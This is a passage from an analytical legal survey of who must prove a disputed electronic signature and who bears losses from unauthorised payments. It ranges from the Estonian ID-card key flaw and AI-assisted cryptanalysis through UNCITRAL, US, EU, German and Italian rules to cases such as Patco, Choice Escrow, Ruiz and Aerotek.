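A fingerprint reader would make it harder to lend a key, but it wouldn't show whether the person understood the document or was acting freely. Hardware therefore does little to establish the fourth link, that the key holder intended or authorised the signature. It also can't determine whether the key holder is legally bound or who must cover the loss.

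### When the chip or the mathematics fails

Signing hardware can also be flawed. Estonia issues residents identity cards that can be used to sign contracts and vote online. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues found a flaw in how chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated RSA keys. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian cards.

Anyone who can factor 33, the number in the shop example's toy key, can work out the private key. The factors are 3 and 11, and subtracting one from each and multiplying the results, 2 and 10, gives 20. The private key is 7, because 7 times the public key, 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. A chip is supposed to choose the two factors of a real key unpredictably, but Infineon's software built them from a formula that left far fewer possibilities. An attacker who knew the formula and had enough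 computing power could calculate a private key from the public key without touching the card.

The Estonian authorities learned of the problem at the end of August 2017, announced it on 5 September and restricted access to the database of public keys. In early November they suspended the affected certificates. Cardholders could update their cards online or at a service point to get new keys that used a different method. The authorities knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

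Affected chips had passed formal security evaluations, which weakens McCullagh and Caelli's case for relying on such evaluations. Roe had warned that letting an attacker generate your key is as dangerous as letting one steal it. He cited a method by which a malicious supplier could produce keys that only the supplier could recover. Nothing suggests that Infineon's flaw was deliberate, but it too meant that a cardholder who had never lent her card or revealed her PIN could face a valid signature that she didn't make.

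RSA keys can also become easier to break over time. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had reduced the computation needed to forge signatures under 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. A 1024-bit modulus n has 309 digits. Two months earlier, an Anthropic researcher had used the company's AI, Claude, and idle graphics chips to factor a 270-digit number, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

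Newer signature schemes are not necessarily safer. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that a researcher using its Claude Mythos Preview model had developed an attack on HAWK, a scheme meant to resist quantum computers. For the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a private key from about $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and its designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process (Birch, 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*).

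On 2 December, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts as saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. For now, Alice's signature on a new order is safe from this kind of attack if she uses a long enough key.

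Old signatures are more exposed to forgery. A mortgage can run for 20 or 30 years, but the lecture slides note that most certificates expire after one year. Roe recommended destroying private keys once their certificates had expired, so that nobody could steal one and backdate a signature. Destroying the key doesn't help if an attacker can calculate it again from the public key and then sign a loan agreement dated 2004. The better protection is to have a notary or time-stamping service register each signature while forgery is still impractical. Roe also described a drastic way to make people register their signatures, by publishing every private key when its certificate expires. An unregistered signature would then be worthless as evidence, because anyone could have made it.

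## Legislatures decide who must prove a disputed signature, 1996–2014

Better hardware and time stamps make false signatures rarer, but a lender may still hold a loan agreement that verifies under Alice's key and that she denies signing. Some countries require the lender to prove that she signed, as it would with an ink signature, while others presume that she did. To rebut that presumption, she may need anything from some evidence that her key was stolen to full proof that someone else used it.

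### The United Nations model laws

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted its Model Law on Electronic Commerce in 1996 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 1999). Article 13 covers electronic messages, signed or not. Its first two paragraphs mostly restate ordinary law. A message is attributed to the person who sent it, or whose authorised representative or automatic system sent it.

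Paragraph 3 goes further by letting a recipient treat a message as the apparent sender's, even if she didn't send it, in two situations. In one, the recipient properly applied a checking procedure that the apparent sender had agreed to in advance. In the other, the message came from someone whose relationship with her or her agent gave them access to her method of identifying herself. A bookkeeper who borrows her signing card would be an example.

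Suppose Alice runs a café and has agreed that a wholesaler will check her orders against her public key. On Monday a thief who has copied the private key orders $5,000 worth of coffee. The wholesaler verifies the signature and ships the coffee on Tuesday, and Alice reports the theft on Wednesday. When the wholesaler shipped the coffee, paragraph 3 entitled it to treat the order as Alice's, and her later notice doesn't change that. If she had reported the theft on Monday evening, in time for the wholesaler to stop the shipment, it could no longer have treated the order as hers. Notice takes effect only once the recipient has had reasonable time to react. The guide gives the example of a just-in-time supplier that needs time to adjust its production.

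A recipient who knew or should have known that a message was false loses this protection in the bookkeeper's case, but not where the parties had agreed on a procedure. Until Alice gave notice, the wholesaler could therefore hold her to an order after following the procedure, even if it knew from another source that she had not sent it. UNCITRAL acknowledges this in the guide and explains that the drafters accepted the risk to keep agreed procedures reliable.

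McCullagh and Caelli read Article 13 as requiring the alleged signer to prove forgery. This is too broad for dealings between strangers, because the guide limits the rule on agreed procedures to parties with a previous agreement. An online lender that had never dealt with Alice would usually have to prove that she sent or authorised the message. In the café example, their reading understates Alice's risk, because she could still owe $5,000 for Monday's coffee even if she proved the theft beyond doubt.

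So Article 13 allocates losses as well as the burden of proof. The guide says the article's purpose is "not to assign responsibility", but later says that a party is responsible for unauthorised messages that result from its negligence. A note from UNCITRAL's secretariat (UNCITRAL, 2026) describes the rules as allocating risk between the parties and suggests that this may explain why countries have not widely enacted paragraphs 3 to 6. The secretariat proposed keeping the first two paragraphs in a new consolidated text, perhaps with a newer rule for automated systems, and left open whether to keep the rest.

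UNCITRAL's 2001 Model Law on Electronic Signatures mainly addresses when an electronic signature is reliable enough to satisfy a law that requires a signature, rather than who must prove a disputed one. Slaw quotes the test, which it traces to NIST. The signing data, such as a private key, must be linked to the signatory alone and must have been under her sole control when she signed. Any later change to the signature must be detectable, and so must any change to the text if the signature is meant to protect it.

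A good hash function makes changes detectable. Sole control is harder to prove because Alice disputes it. To satisfy the test, the lender must prove that she alone controlled the key at the time, and proving that would already win most of the argument about who signed. A lender can prove reliability in other ways, but this would show only that the method was good enough to count as a signature.

The 2001 law also sets out how key holders and relying parties should behave. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Electronic Commerce Part Three* summarises a draft from 2000, under which key holders must take reasonable care of their keys and promptly warn people who might rely on a compromised one. Relying parties bear the consequences if they don't take reasonable steps to verify the signature and check whether the certificate is still valid. The Commission compares a key with the PIN for a cash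 machine. A customer who gives the PIN to someone else is likely to be liable for withdrawals, but one who has guarded it carefully is not.

The Commission decided against enacting these duties, but thought courts could use them as standards of best practice when deciding what the parties owed each other. That could help a lender sue Alice for carelessness without proving that she took out the loan. UNCITRAL left the duties of relying parties out of its 2022 model law on identity and trust services, and the 2026 note treats their future as an open question.

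### Australia and the United States keep the ordinary burden

The Australian expert group that rejected Article 13 in 1998 wanted electronic commerce to follow existing law wherever possible. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Electronic Commerce Part Two* quotes the group's view that "discrimination between media should be avoided", which comes from a passage about acknowledging receipt of messages. The Commission also decided against a clause modelled on Article 13 and left attribution to New Zealand's general law.

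Under section 15 of Australia's *Electronic Transactions Act 1999*, a message binds its apparent sender only if she sent or authorised it. The lender can offer the valid signature as evidence, but has to persuade the court that Alice or someone acting for her sent the message.

The section has two qualifications. It preserves the law of apparent authority, so if Alice led the lender to believe that her brother could sign for her, his signature may bind her even if she had privately told him not to. It also applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a lender could write a rule like Article 13 into its standard terms, although consumer law might stop it from enforcing that rule.

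Section 15 applies for the purposes of federal law, and the states have their own acts. The *Electronic Transactions Bill 2000* repeated the rule for New South Wales. The federal rule is still in force. The most recent amendments to the federal Act, which took effect on 5 December 2025, changed only a provision on citizenship documents.

In the United States, contract law is mostly state law. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) was a model for all the states, and nearly every one has since enacted it. Section 9, which the Massachusetts Legislature's *Attribution of electronic signature; effect* contains in full, attributes a signature to a person if it "was the act of the person". The relying party can show this "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure worked.

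The section doesn't mention the burden of proof, so the ordinary rule applies and the lender must prove that the signature was Alice's act. It might produce her certificate, a log of the code it sent to her phone and a record of the money arriving in her account. Alice might reply that her brother had her phone that day and could also use the account. According to the drafters' official comment, the strength of a security procedure affects only how much weight the evidence deserves. (Courts have since had to decide how much such evidence proves.)

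Section 9 also treats who signed and what the signature meant as separate questions. Once the lender has proved that Alice signed, the legal effect depends on the context and any agreement between the parties. Alice can still argue that she thought she was saving a draft. Under Utah's Digital Signature Act, by contrast, a court presumed both that the signature was the key holder's and that the signer had intended to sign.

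### Utah repeals its Act

Utah enacted the Uniform Act in 2000 but kept its Digital Signature Act for another six years. The governor signed the repeal of the older law on 10 March 2006, and it took effect on 1 May. The bill before the Legislature contained no explanation for the repeal. It amended other state laws, including those on corporate filings, to refer to the Uniform Act instead of the Digital Signature Act.

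The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* gives two reasons for the repeal. The Uniform Act and a 2000 federal law favored no particular technology, which conflicted with Utah's commitment to digital signatures, and public-key infrastructure had not caught on in the state.

Critics had complained that the presumptions were unfair to key holders, but neither reason for the repeal was about fairness. Slaw quotes the imagined headline "grandma chooses weak password, loses house". Because so few signatures were in use, Utah learned little about how its presumptions would work in a trial. But the repeal is evidence that strong presumptions alone don't make a technology popular.

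### Equivalence to a handwritten signature

The European Union's 1999 Directive on electronic signatures required member states to treat the most secure signatures like handwritten ones, but it didn't decide who must prove a disputed signature. To qualify, a signature had to identify the signatory, reveal any later change to the data and be created by means that the signatory could keep under their sole control. It also had to be made with a secure signing device and backed by a certificate that met the Directive's standards.

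The eIDAS Regulation of 2014 replaced the Directive in July 2016 and applies directly in every member state. It calls such signatures "qualified", and Article 25 gives them the "equivalent legal effect of a handwritten signature". Courts can't reject other electronic signatures as evidence merely because they are electronic or not qualified.

Equivalence matters when the law requires a signature. If a guarantee is valid only with a handwritten signature, a qualified electronic one will generally do, unless national law specifically excludes it. But a handwritten signature doesn't prove who wrote it. When Alice denies signing a paper contract, the lender typically has to call witnesses or a handwriting expert. With an electronic signature of the same legal effect, the lender still has to show that it is hers, unless national law adds a presumption. According to the recitals to eIDAS, national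 law defines the legal effect of electronic signatures, apart from this equivalence.

The EU could have written a presumption for qualified signatures but did not. Article 35 of the same regulation creates a presumption that data under a qualified electronic seal is intact and that its stated origin is correct. Organisations use these seals to show that a document came from them.

The EU's 2024 amendment to eIDAS left the equivalence rule unchanged and moved the rule on recognising signatures from other member states to a new article. It also created qualified electronic ledgers, whose records are presumed to be intact and in the correct order. That presumption doesn't cover whether the person named in a record authorised it.

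The main practical change for people like Alice is the European digital identity wallet, an app that each member state must offer by the end of 2026. It must let individuals make qualified signatures free of charge, although states can limit this to non-professional use. If the wallets become popular, many more people will have keys covered by national presumptions.

### Presumptions in Canada, Germany and Italy

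Canada's presumption for secure electronic signatures is comparatively weak. According to Slaw, section 31.4 of the Canada Evidence Act lets the government create presumptions by regulation. Section 5 of the Secure Electronic Signature Regulations contains this one. It covers signatures made with a prescribed process and applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", so on a natural reading, credible evidence from Alice would be enough to remove it. It is also part of federal evidence law, so it wouldn't ordinarily apply to a loan dispute under provincial law.

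Germany introduced its rule in 2001 and later moved it to section 371a of the Code of Civil Procedure. Since 2017 the section has relied on the eIDAS procedure for validating a qualified signature. If validation succeeds, the court treats the declaration as genuine unless Alice presents facts that raise serious doubt about whether she made it. She doesn't have to prove who did. If she presents such facts, such as hospital records showing that she was under anaesthetic at the time of signing, the lender has to prove by other means that she signed.

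German law treats a signed private document as full proof that the signatory made the statement in it, but if she disputes the signature, the other side must first prove it is genuine. A valid qualified signature gives the lender an advantage over paper because it counts as that proof unless Alice can raise serious doubt.

Italy is stricter. Its Digital Administration Code of 2005 presumes that the holder used the signing device unless she proves otherwise. A 2017 reform moved this presumption to Article 20. With an ordinary paper signature, Alice could formally disown the handwriting, and the lender would have to ask the court to verify it. With a qualified or digital signature, she has to prove that she didn't use the device, and showing that somebody else might have used it isn't enough.

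The Italian presumption concerns the second link in the chain of proof, that the key holder used the key. It doesn't directly establish that she saw the right document or intended to borrow money. But she may find it hard to dispute those points if her main defence is that she never touched the device.

The table compares what happens when Alice denies the signature. Unless it states otherwise, the ordinary civil standard of proof in each country applies.

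| Rule | What the relying party must prove | How Alice can answer | Who loses if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Act, until 2006 | The signature verifies with a valid certificate from a licensed authority | Evidence of forgery, according to the drafters; clear and convincing evidence, according to Biddle | Alice, on Biddle's reading |
| UNCITRAL 1996, Article 13, agreed procedure | It properly applied the procedure | Notice of the problem in time; later proof of theft is not enough | Alice |
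| UNCITRAL 2001, reliability test | The method met the test or was otherwise reliable | Evidence that it was unreliable | Left to national law |
| Australia, section 15 | Alice sent or authorised the message | No presumption to rebut; she can contest the evidence | Relying party |
| US Uniform Act, section 9 | The signature was Alice's act | No presumption to rebut; she can contest the evidence | Relying party |
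| EU, eIDAS Article 25 | Left to national law | Left to national law | Left to national law |
| Canada, secure electronic signature | The signature used the prescribed process | Evidence to the contrary | Relying party, if Alice produces such evidence |
| Germany, section 371a | The qualified signature is valid | Facts that raise serious doubt | Relying party, if the doubt is serious |
| Italy, Article 20 | The signature is a valid qualified or digital one | Proof that the use of the device was not hers | Alice |

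### Cheap proof and unequal evidence

The best argument for a presumption is that most valid signatures are genuine. Suppose 100 borrowers deny signing identical loans, 80 are lying and 20 are victims of theft, and neither side has any evidence beyond the signature. Putting the burden of proof on the lender lets 80 people escape loans they took out, while putting it on the borrowers makes 20 people repay money they never received. A presumption therefore produces fewer wrong results. It also saves the lender from hiring an expert for every small loan, and might encourage lending to strangers online.

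But the rule affects these numbers. If a bare denial is enough to win, more borrowers will falsely deny signing. If lenders almost always win, they have less reason to notice when 20 new customers all ask for the money to go to the same unfamiliar account. The two kinds of mistake also do different amounts of harm. A lender can spread its losses over thousands of loans, whereas a large debt could ruin a victim.

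The claim that presumptions promote wider use is weaker. Utah had strong presumptions and its system failed to catch on, while electronic signatures became routine in the United States under section 9, which has none. This shows that businesses will accept electronic signatures without a presumption. Utah's failure doesn't prove that presumptions discourage people, because certificates were also expensive and awkward to use.

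Defenders of presumptions also argue, as Jueneman did, that the key holder has better access to the evidence. Alice does know some facts that a lender can't easily find out, such as where she was, who could reach her card and whether she told anyone her PIN. But the lender or the signing service has the log of the signing session, the network address and the details of the account that received the money.

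The German rule fits this division of evidence better than the Italian one. It requires Alice to present concrete facts, which deters bare denials, but not to reconstruct the whole fraud. For example, an attacker could calculate the keys of some Estonian identity cards without touching the cards. Under a rule like Germany's, a cardholder could point to the published flaw in her chip and argue that it raised serious doubt, while a rule like Italy's might require her to show that someone had actually exploited the flaw to sign in her name. The German rule would lose much of this advantage if judges required detailed technical proof of an attack before finding serious doubt. The Italian rule would become fairer if courts readily ordered lenders and signing services to hand over their logs.

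The EU's liability rules for certification authorities and other trust service providers take account of unequal access to evidence. Under Article 13 of eIDAS, if a qualified provider breaches its duties and causes a loss, the provider is presumed to have acted intentionally or negligently unless it proves otherwise. The provider has the staff and records to explain what went wrong. A victim must still prove the breach and the loss, and if a thief used the victim's phone and PIN, the provider may not have breached any duty.

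## Payment law shares out losses without settling who acted, 1970 onward

Signature laws try to establish whether Alice signed, and the answer determines who bears the loss. Payment law instead limits in advance how much a customer can lose to a thief. The US Congress set such a limit for credit cards in 1970. Under section 1643 of the federal consumer credit law, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, even if she was careless, and nothing for a thief's purchases after she reports the card missing. She owes even the $50 only if the issuer warned her about the liability, told her how to report a loss and provided a way to identify the authorised user.

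If the issuer sues, it must prove either that the cardholder authorised the purchases or that it met the conditions for charging her the $50. In *Crestar Bank v. Cheevers*, a District of Columbia appeal, a bank claimed $4,231.76 plus interest from a man who said he had neither made nor authorised most of the charges. The bank lost because it did not meet its burden of proof, and the law did not require anyone to find out who had used the card.

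The cap doesn't help a cardholder who gave someone permission to use the card. America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* explains that this person's authority can continue even if he uses the card for something the cardholder never agreed to. If Alice lends her brother her card for groceries and he buys a television, she may owe the full price.

### Reporting deadlines for electronic transfers

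The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and other electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. As with credit cards, the bank must prove that the customer authorised a disputed transfer, but her maximum loss depends on how quickly she reports the problem. She loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card is gone, and at most $500 if she takes longer. She also has 60 days from the date the bank sends a statement to report any unauthorised transfer on it. If she misses that deadline, her liability for later transfers is unlimited until she reports the problem.

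Suppose Alice discovers on Monday that her debit card is missing. A thief withdraws $300 on Tuesday and plans to withdraw $600 on Friday. If she calls the bank on Wednesday, the thief never gets the $600 and she loses $50. If she waits until the following Monday, she would owe $50 for the first withdrawal and $600 for the second, but the limit reduces her total to $500. If she ignores her statements and the thief takes another $2,000 after the 60 days run out, she owes $2,500. To charge her more than the first $50, the bank must show that a prompt report would have prevented the later withdrawals.

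The deadlines make Alice responsible for the part of the loss she can control. She may not be able to stop a thief, but she is the first to know her card is missing. Her carelessness before the theft doesn't increase her liability. According to the official commentary on the rules, even a customer who wrote her PIN on the card keeps the same limits.

### A different bargain for businesses

Transfers from business accounts usually come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a 1989 model law that every state has enacted. By default, the bank is responsible for a transfer that its customer did not authorise. But the order binds the customer "whether or not authorized", and the bank can shift the whole loss to the customer, if the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith.

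Proving theft is therefore not enough for the customer to avoid the loss, just as it did not help the café owner under UNCITRAL's Article 13. The customer must also prove that the thief did not get in through the customer's staff, computers or any other source it controlled. A company with a virus on its bookkeeper's computer can't prove this, even if it did nothing wrong.

A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the size and pattern of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and the methods in general use at similar banks.

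In *Patco v. People's United* (2012), the bank failed this test. During a week in May 2009, thieves used an employee's password and the answers to her security questions to send six payments totaling $588,851 from the account of Patco, a small construction company in Maine. The bank blocked or recovered $243,407, which left a loss of $345,444. Nobody established for certain how the thieves got the answers.

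The bank's software had given the first payment a risk score of 790 out of 1,000, while Patco's payments usually scored between 10 and 214. But nobody at the bank was monitoring the scores, and the payments went through. The bank had also lowered the threshold for asking security questions from $100,000 to $1, so Patco's staff had to type the answers for almost every payment. This gave spying software many more chances to record them. The federal appeals court in Boston held that these failures together made the procedure commercially unreasonable, and overturned a judgment for the bank. It left open whether Patco had neglected duties of its own. The bank then settled, repaying the missing $345,000 with interest.

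The customer lost in *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014). Choice, a Missouri company that held money for property sales, lost $440,000 in March 2010 when a thief used an employee's login to wire it to Cyprus. BancorpSouth had offered "dual control", under which one employee enters a payment and another approves it, but Choice had refused it in writing. A few months before the theft, Choice had asked whether the bank could block transfers to foreign banks, and the bank had replied that it couldn't and recommended dual control. The federal appeals court in St. Louis held that dual control was a reasonable procedure for Choice. Under Article 4A, a customer bears the loss if it turns down a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to be bound by orders sent under the one it prefers.

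In both cases the thief had the correct login details and the customer had not sent the orders. The courts could decide who should pay by examining the bank's procedures, which left far more evidence than events on an employee's computer. This gives banks a reason to offer better security, but also to collect signed refusals from customers. Choice could select only from the options the bank offered, which did not include the control it had asked for.

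### What a bank's log proves in the European Union

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015) combines a cap on customers' losses with an explicit rule about evidence. Banks can contract out of parts of it with business customers. *Identity Theft in Consumer Finance* (Kalamees, 2025) explains how the main articles fit together. Under Article 73, the bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next working day, unless it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud. Article 74 lets the bank charge the customer up to €50, but not if she couldn't have detected the theft of her card or codes before the payment. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she failed, intentionally or through gross negligence, to protect her card or codes.

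Suppose a thief steals Alice's phone, guesses her PIN and sends himself €8,000. If she was careless, she loses €50 and the bank loses €7,950. If she was grossly negligent, she can lose all €8,000. Oxford Law Blogs' *Who Pays When Things Go Wrong?* points out that the directive doesn't define gross negligence, so each country interprets it in a rather ad hoc way.

Article 72 applies when Alice denies having authorised the payment. According to Better Regulation's *Article 72 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions*, the bank must prove that it authenticated and accurately recorded the payment and that no technical fault affected it. This is roughly the first link in the chain of proof, which shows that somebody used the right credentials. But in the wording Lawplayer reproduces, the recorded use of a card or other payment instrument "shall in itself not necessarily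 be sufficient" to prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. A bank that alleges fraud or gross negligence must produce supporting evidence.

Kalamees reads the article to mean that a record of use can't prove consent on its own. The word "necessarily" makes the rule weaker, because a court can still find the record convincing in a particular case. German courts have to some extent treated strong customer authentication as initial evidence of consent, which the customer then has to answer. (Strong authentication combines at least two of something the customer knows, something she has and a physical trait such as a fingerprint.) Kalamees agrees that authentication should count as some evidence, but wants courts also to weigh the customer's account and the bank's technical evidence, such as the type of device used.

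Some banks have tried to get around the rule with standard terms that presume the customer consented to any payment made with her credentials. Kalamees argues that courts should refuse to apply such terms to consumers, because the terms would leave the customer with all the risk of theft.

### Making the bank pay for weak security

The economic argument for these rules is that a bank, unlike a customer, can improve its system. The bank chooses the login method, sees all its customers' payments and can hold a suspicious transfer. Suppose monitoring software costs a bank €200,000 a year and prevents €500,000 of fraud. A bank that refunds its customers gains €300,000 by buying the software. If customers bear the losses, the bank loses €200,000 by buying it, and no single customer would pay to protect all the others.

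Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) compared how countries handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. By Anderson's account, the European banks became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while the American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the burden of proof caused the difference. But its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that fraud falls when customers have to pay for it.

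The EU directive applies the same logic to particular security measures. If the bank doesn't require strong authentication, the customer pays nothing unless she acted fraudulently. Article 92 of the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025) entitles a bank that has refunded a customer to recover the money from another payment company responsible for the loss, including one that failed to use strong authentication.

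Biddle worries that the cap in the credit card rule invites carelessness and false claims, and the same concern applies to all these limits. The US deadlines and the EU exception for gross negligence are meant to give customers some reason to be careful, but a vague exception can give a bank an excuse to reject honest customers' claims.

There is little evidence on how customers respond. In 2023 Norway extended similar limits to loans that fraudsters take out with other people's electronic IDs. According to Kalamees, this does not seem to have made people careless or led to false claims. Lenders appear to have invested in better security, and this type of fraud seems to have declined, but researchers have yet to establish by how much and why. A couple of years in one country can't rule out that customers become less careful, though so far any such effect seems small compared with what the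 lenders did.

### When a fraudster gets the customer to approve the payment

The older rules divide payments into authorised and unauthorised ones, which works well enough for stolen cards but less well when the payer is tricked. Suppose a caller claiming to be from Alice's bank tells her that hackers are emptying her account and that she must move €8,000 to a "safe" one. She logs in, enters the fraudster's account number and approves the transfer. US consumer law defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiated, so hers doesn't qualify. Under the EU directive, the bank can say that she consented and that it owes her nothing. If the caller had stolen her phone and made the same transfer himself, she might have lost only €50.

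A payment that the fraudster enters and the customer approves is harder to classify. The fraudster may already be logged in to Alice's account when he calls and asks her to tap a button on her phone to "confirm her identity". The directive requires the bank to link her approval to a specific amount and payee, and some systems show these clearly on the screen. Kalamees found that fraudsters in Norway succeed even then, by persuading victims that the tap will reverse a fraudulent payment or by relying on them to tap in a panic without reading. A trustworthy display therefore gives little protection against someone who can explain away what it shows.

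Norway's complaints board for financial services treats these payments as unauthorised because it holds that people consent to a payment only if they know they are approving one. Some payment companies consider this far too lenient. Kalamees defends the board's approach but concedes that contract law usually makes people bear the risk of their mistaken statements to innocent parties, and that customers could feign confusion. Kalamees argues that the directive already deals with both problems, because a grossly negligent customer may still have to bear the loss and a bank can withhold a refund if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud.

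An EU Payment Services Regulation would change some of these rules, but it is not yet law. The Commission proposed it in June 2023, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 27 November 2025, according to DLA Piper's *PSD3 and PSR* (2026). Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so banks would not have to follow it before the autumn of 2028.

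Under the agreed text from the Council of the EU (2026), a bank would have to prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment, whereas the corresponding provision of the directive mentions only authentication. The text also treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party initiated it without the customer's consent. This supports the Norwegian board's approach, although a bank could still argue that the customer consented when she tapped the button.

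Article 59 creates a new right to a refund for payments that the customer did authorise. It covers consumers deceived by a fraudster who posed as their own bank through channels that appear to belong to it, such as a faked caller number. The victim must promptly notify the bank and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to refund the full amount or justify a refusal, and it has the burden of proving fraud or gross negligence. Parliament had wanted to include fraudsters who pose as any other relevant public or private body, but the final text does not. Britain chose a broader rule in October 2024, requiring refunds of up to £85,000 for most bank-transfer scams against consumers. The victim's bank and the fraudster's bank split the cost, which gives the fraudster's bank a reason to check its customers too.

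Article 65 of the EU text would require a bank to suspend a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If the bank lets the payment through anyway, the customer would bear none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. The bank would have to prove that it complied, which would be difficult if it had ignored a risk score like Patco's 790. The article could also help a mother who sends money to a stranger posing as her son on WhatsApp. The Portugal Brief notes that Article 59 doesn't cover her, so she may recover nothing unless her bank had reason to suspect fraud.

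## Courts test electronic signatures and computer records, 2014 onward

Payment law can often settle who bears a loss without establishing who acted, but contract law rarely can. If an employer produces a signed agreement and the worker denies signing it, a judge has to decide whether she did. In the United States and Australia, the employer normally has to prove that she signed, as it would with an ink signature.

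Most of the signatures in these cases are clicks, typed names or uploaded images, and certified keys rarely appear. The signature chapter in Mason and Seng's textbook *Electronic Evidence and Electronic Signatures* (5th ed., 2021) groups disputes about typed names by subject, such as loans, employment, guarantees and wills. It does the same for names in email addresses and for scanned signatures. The headings under digital signatures cover keys, certificates and the burden of proof, but do not group disputes by subject.

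The common-law courts have therefore barely tested the presumptions of the 1990s. Utah's Act would not have helped an employer whose workers clicked a box on a hiring website, because its presumptions covered only certified keys. Its drafters also expected an independent certification authority to vouch for the signer. In the click cases, the company that wants to enforce the contract usually runs the signing system or pays the firm that does, and its own records are the main evidence against the person who denies signing. (Nordic courts have had to deal with real keys, in disputes over electronic IDs.)

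### An employer that couldn't explain how it knew

Ernesto Ruiz, a service technician, sued the Californian company Moss Bros. Auto Group over unpaid wages, for himself and other workers. The company asked the court to send his claim to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge. It relied on a 2011 agreement that required arbitration and barred group claims. According to *It Must Have Been Some Other Ernesto Zamora Ruiz* (2015), the company's copy had his name and the words "(Electronic Signature)" printed under the signature line.

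In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto* (published on Midpage), the company relied on a statement by an employee, Mary Main, that Ruiz had signed an arbitration agreement on 21 September 2011. She described how employees used a unique login and password to complete their paperwork, but not how she could tell that Ruiz had signed the agreement. Ruiz replied that he did not remember signing it and would not have signed it if anyone had shown it to him. The trial court refused to order arbitration. The appeal court agreed in December 2014 because the company had not proved that the signature was Ruiz's act, as section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act requires.

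A denial as mild as "I don't recall" was thus enough to make the employer prove its case. But the law firm Seyfarth notes that the court called the standard "not difficult" to meet.

Employers soon learned what to put in their statements. National Law Review's *A Fact-Intensive Inquiry* (2025) follows the Californian cases after Ruiz. In Espejo (2016), the employer won because it explained that the worker had to replace his assigned password with his own before he could reach the documents, so only he could have entered his name. In Bannister (2021), the employer lost because it had no individual logins, and one member of staff may have typed in the details of as many as 20 colleagues. In Garcia (2024), the employer described a system much like the one in Espejo, but the worker won after noticing that the arbitration agreement had no date, time or IP address (the network address of the device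 used), although her other hiring forms showed an IP address.

The National Law Review article overstates the significance of *Garcia* by describing it as requiring employers to eliminate even imaginary doubts, a higher standard than for a criminal conviction. Garcia had pointed to a specific gap in the employer's records, the trial judge found it convincing, and the appeal court deferred to that finding. Her objection also took almost no effort to make, because the evidence was visible in the documents themselves.

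### Four denials against one hiring system

The Texas Supreme Court was much more generous to an employer in May 2021. Aerotek, a staffing company, had hired four people for a construction project. They lost their jobs soon after starting and sued for racial discrimination and retaliation. When Aerotek asked for arbitration, all four admitted completing its online hiring process but swore that they had never seen or signed an arbitration agreement.

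In *Aerotek, Inc. v. Boyd*, Chief Justice Hecht, writing for eight of the nine justices, explained how the system worked. Each applicant received an email with a unique link, created a user ID and password, and chose security questions. The applicant first agreed to be bound by electronic documents. After some further forms, the software unlocked four more documents, including the arbitration agreement. Applicants could sign these in any order but could not submit the application until they had signed them all. For nearly every step, the software stored the applicant's identifier and the time. One of the four applicants, Michael Marshall, signed the first agreement at 6:31 p.m., signed the arbitration agreement at 6:42, and submitted his application at 6:43.

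Aerotek's main witness was Phaedra Marsh, a program manager who had specified how the software should behave and tested it, but was not an IT expert. She demonstrated the software in court on a laptop. She testified that the process hadn't changed since the four used it, that nobody could finish without signing the arbitration agreement, and that Aerotek couldn't alter a form after an applicant submitted it. The only fault she described was a server failure that stopped an applicant from responding to the email immediately.

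The trial judge sided with the workers. A divided appeal court upheld the decision, noting that Aerotek had brought no witness from the software developer. The Supreme Court reversed it. The majority held that Aerotek's evidence was conclusive, which in Texas means reasonable people could not disagree about it. Once Aerotek had proved its security procedures, the workers had to show how their signatures could have got onto the agreements if they had not signed, and their sworn denials did not show this. According to Hecht, the workers could have asked for forensic tests of the software but never did.

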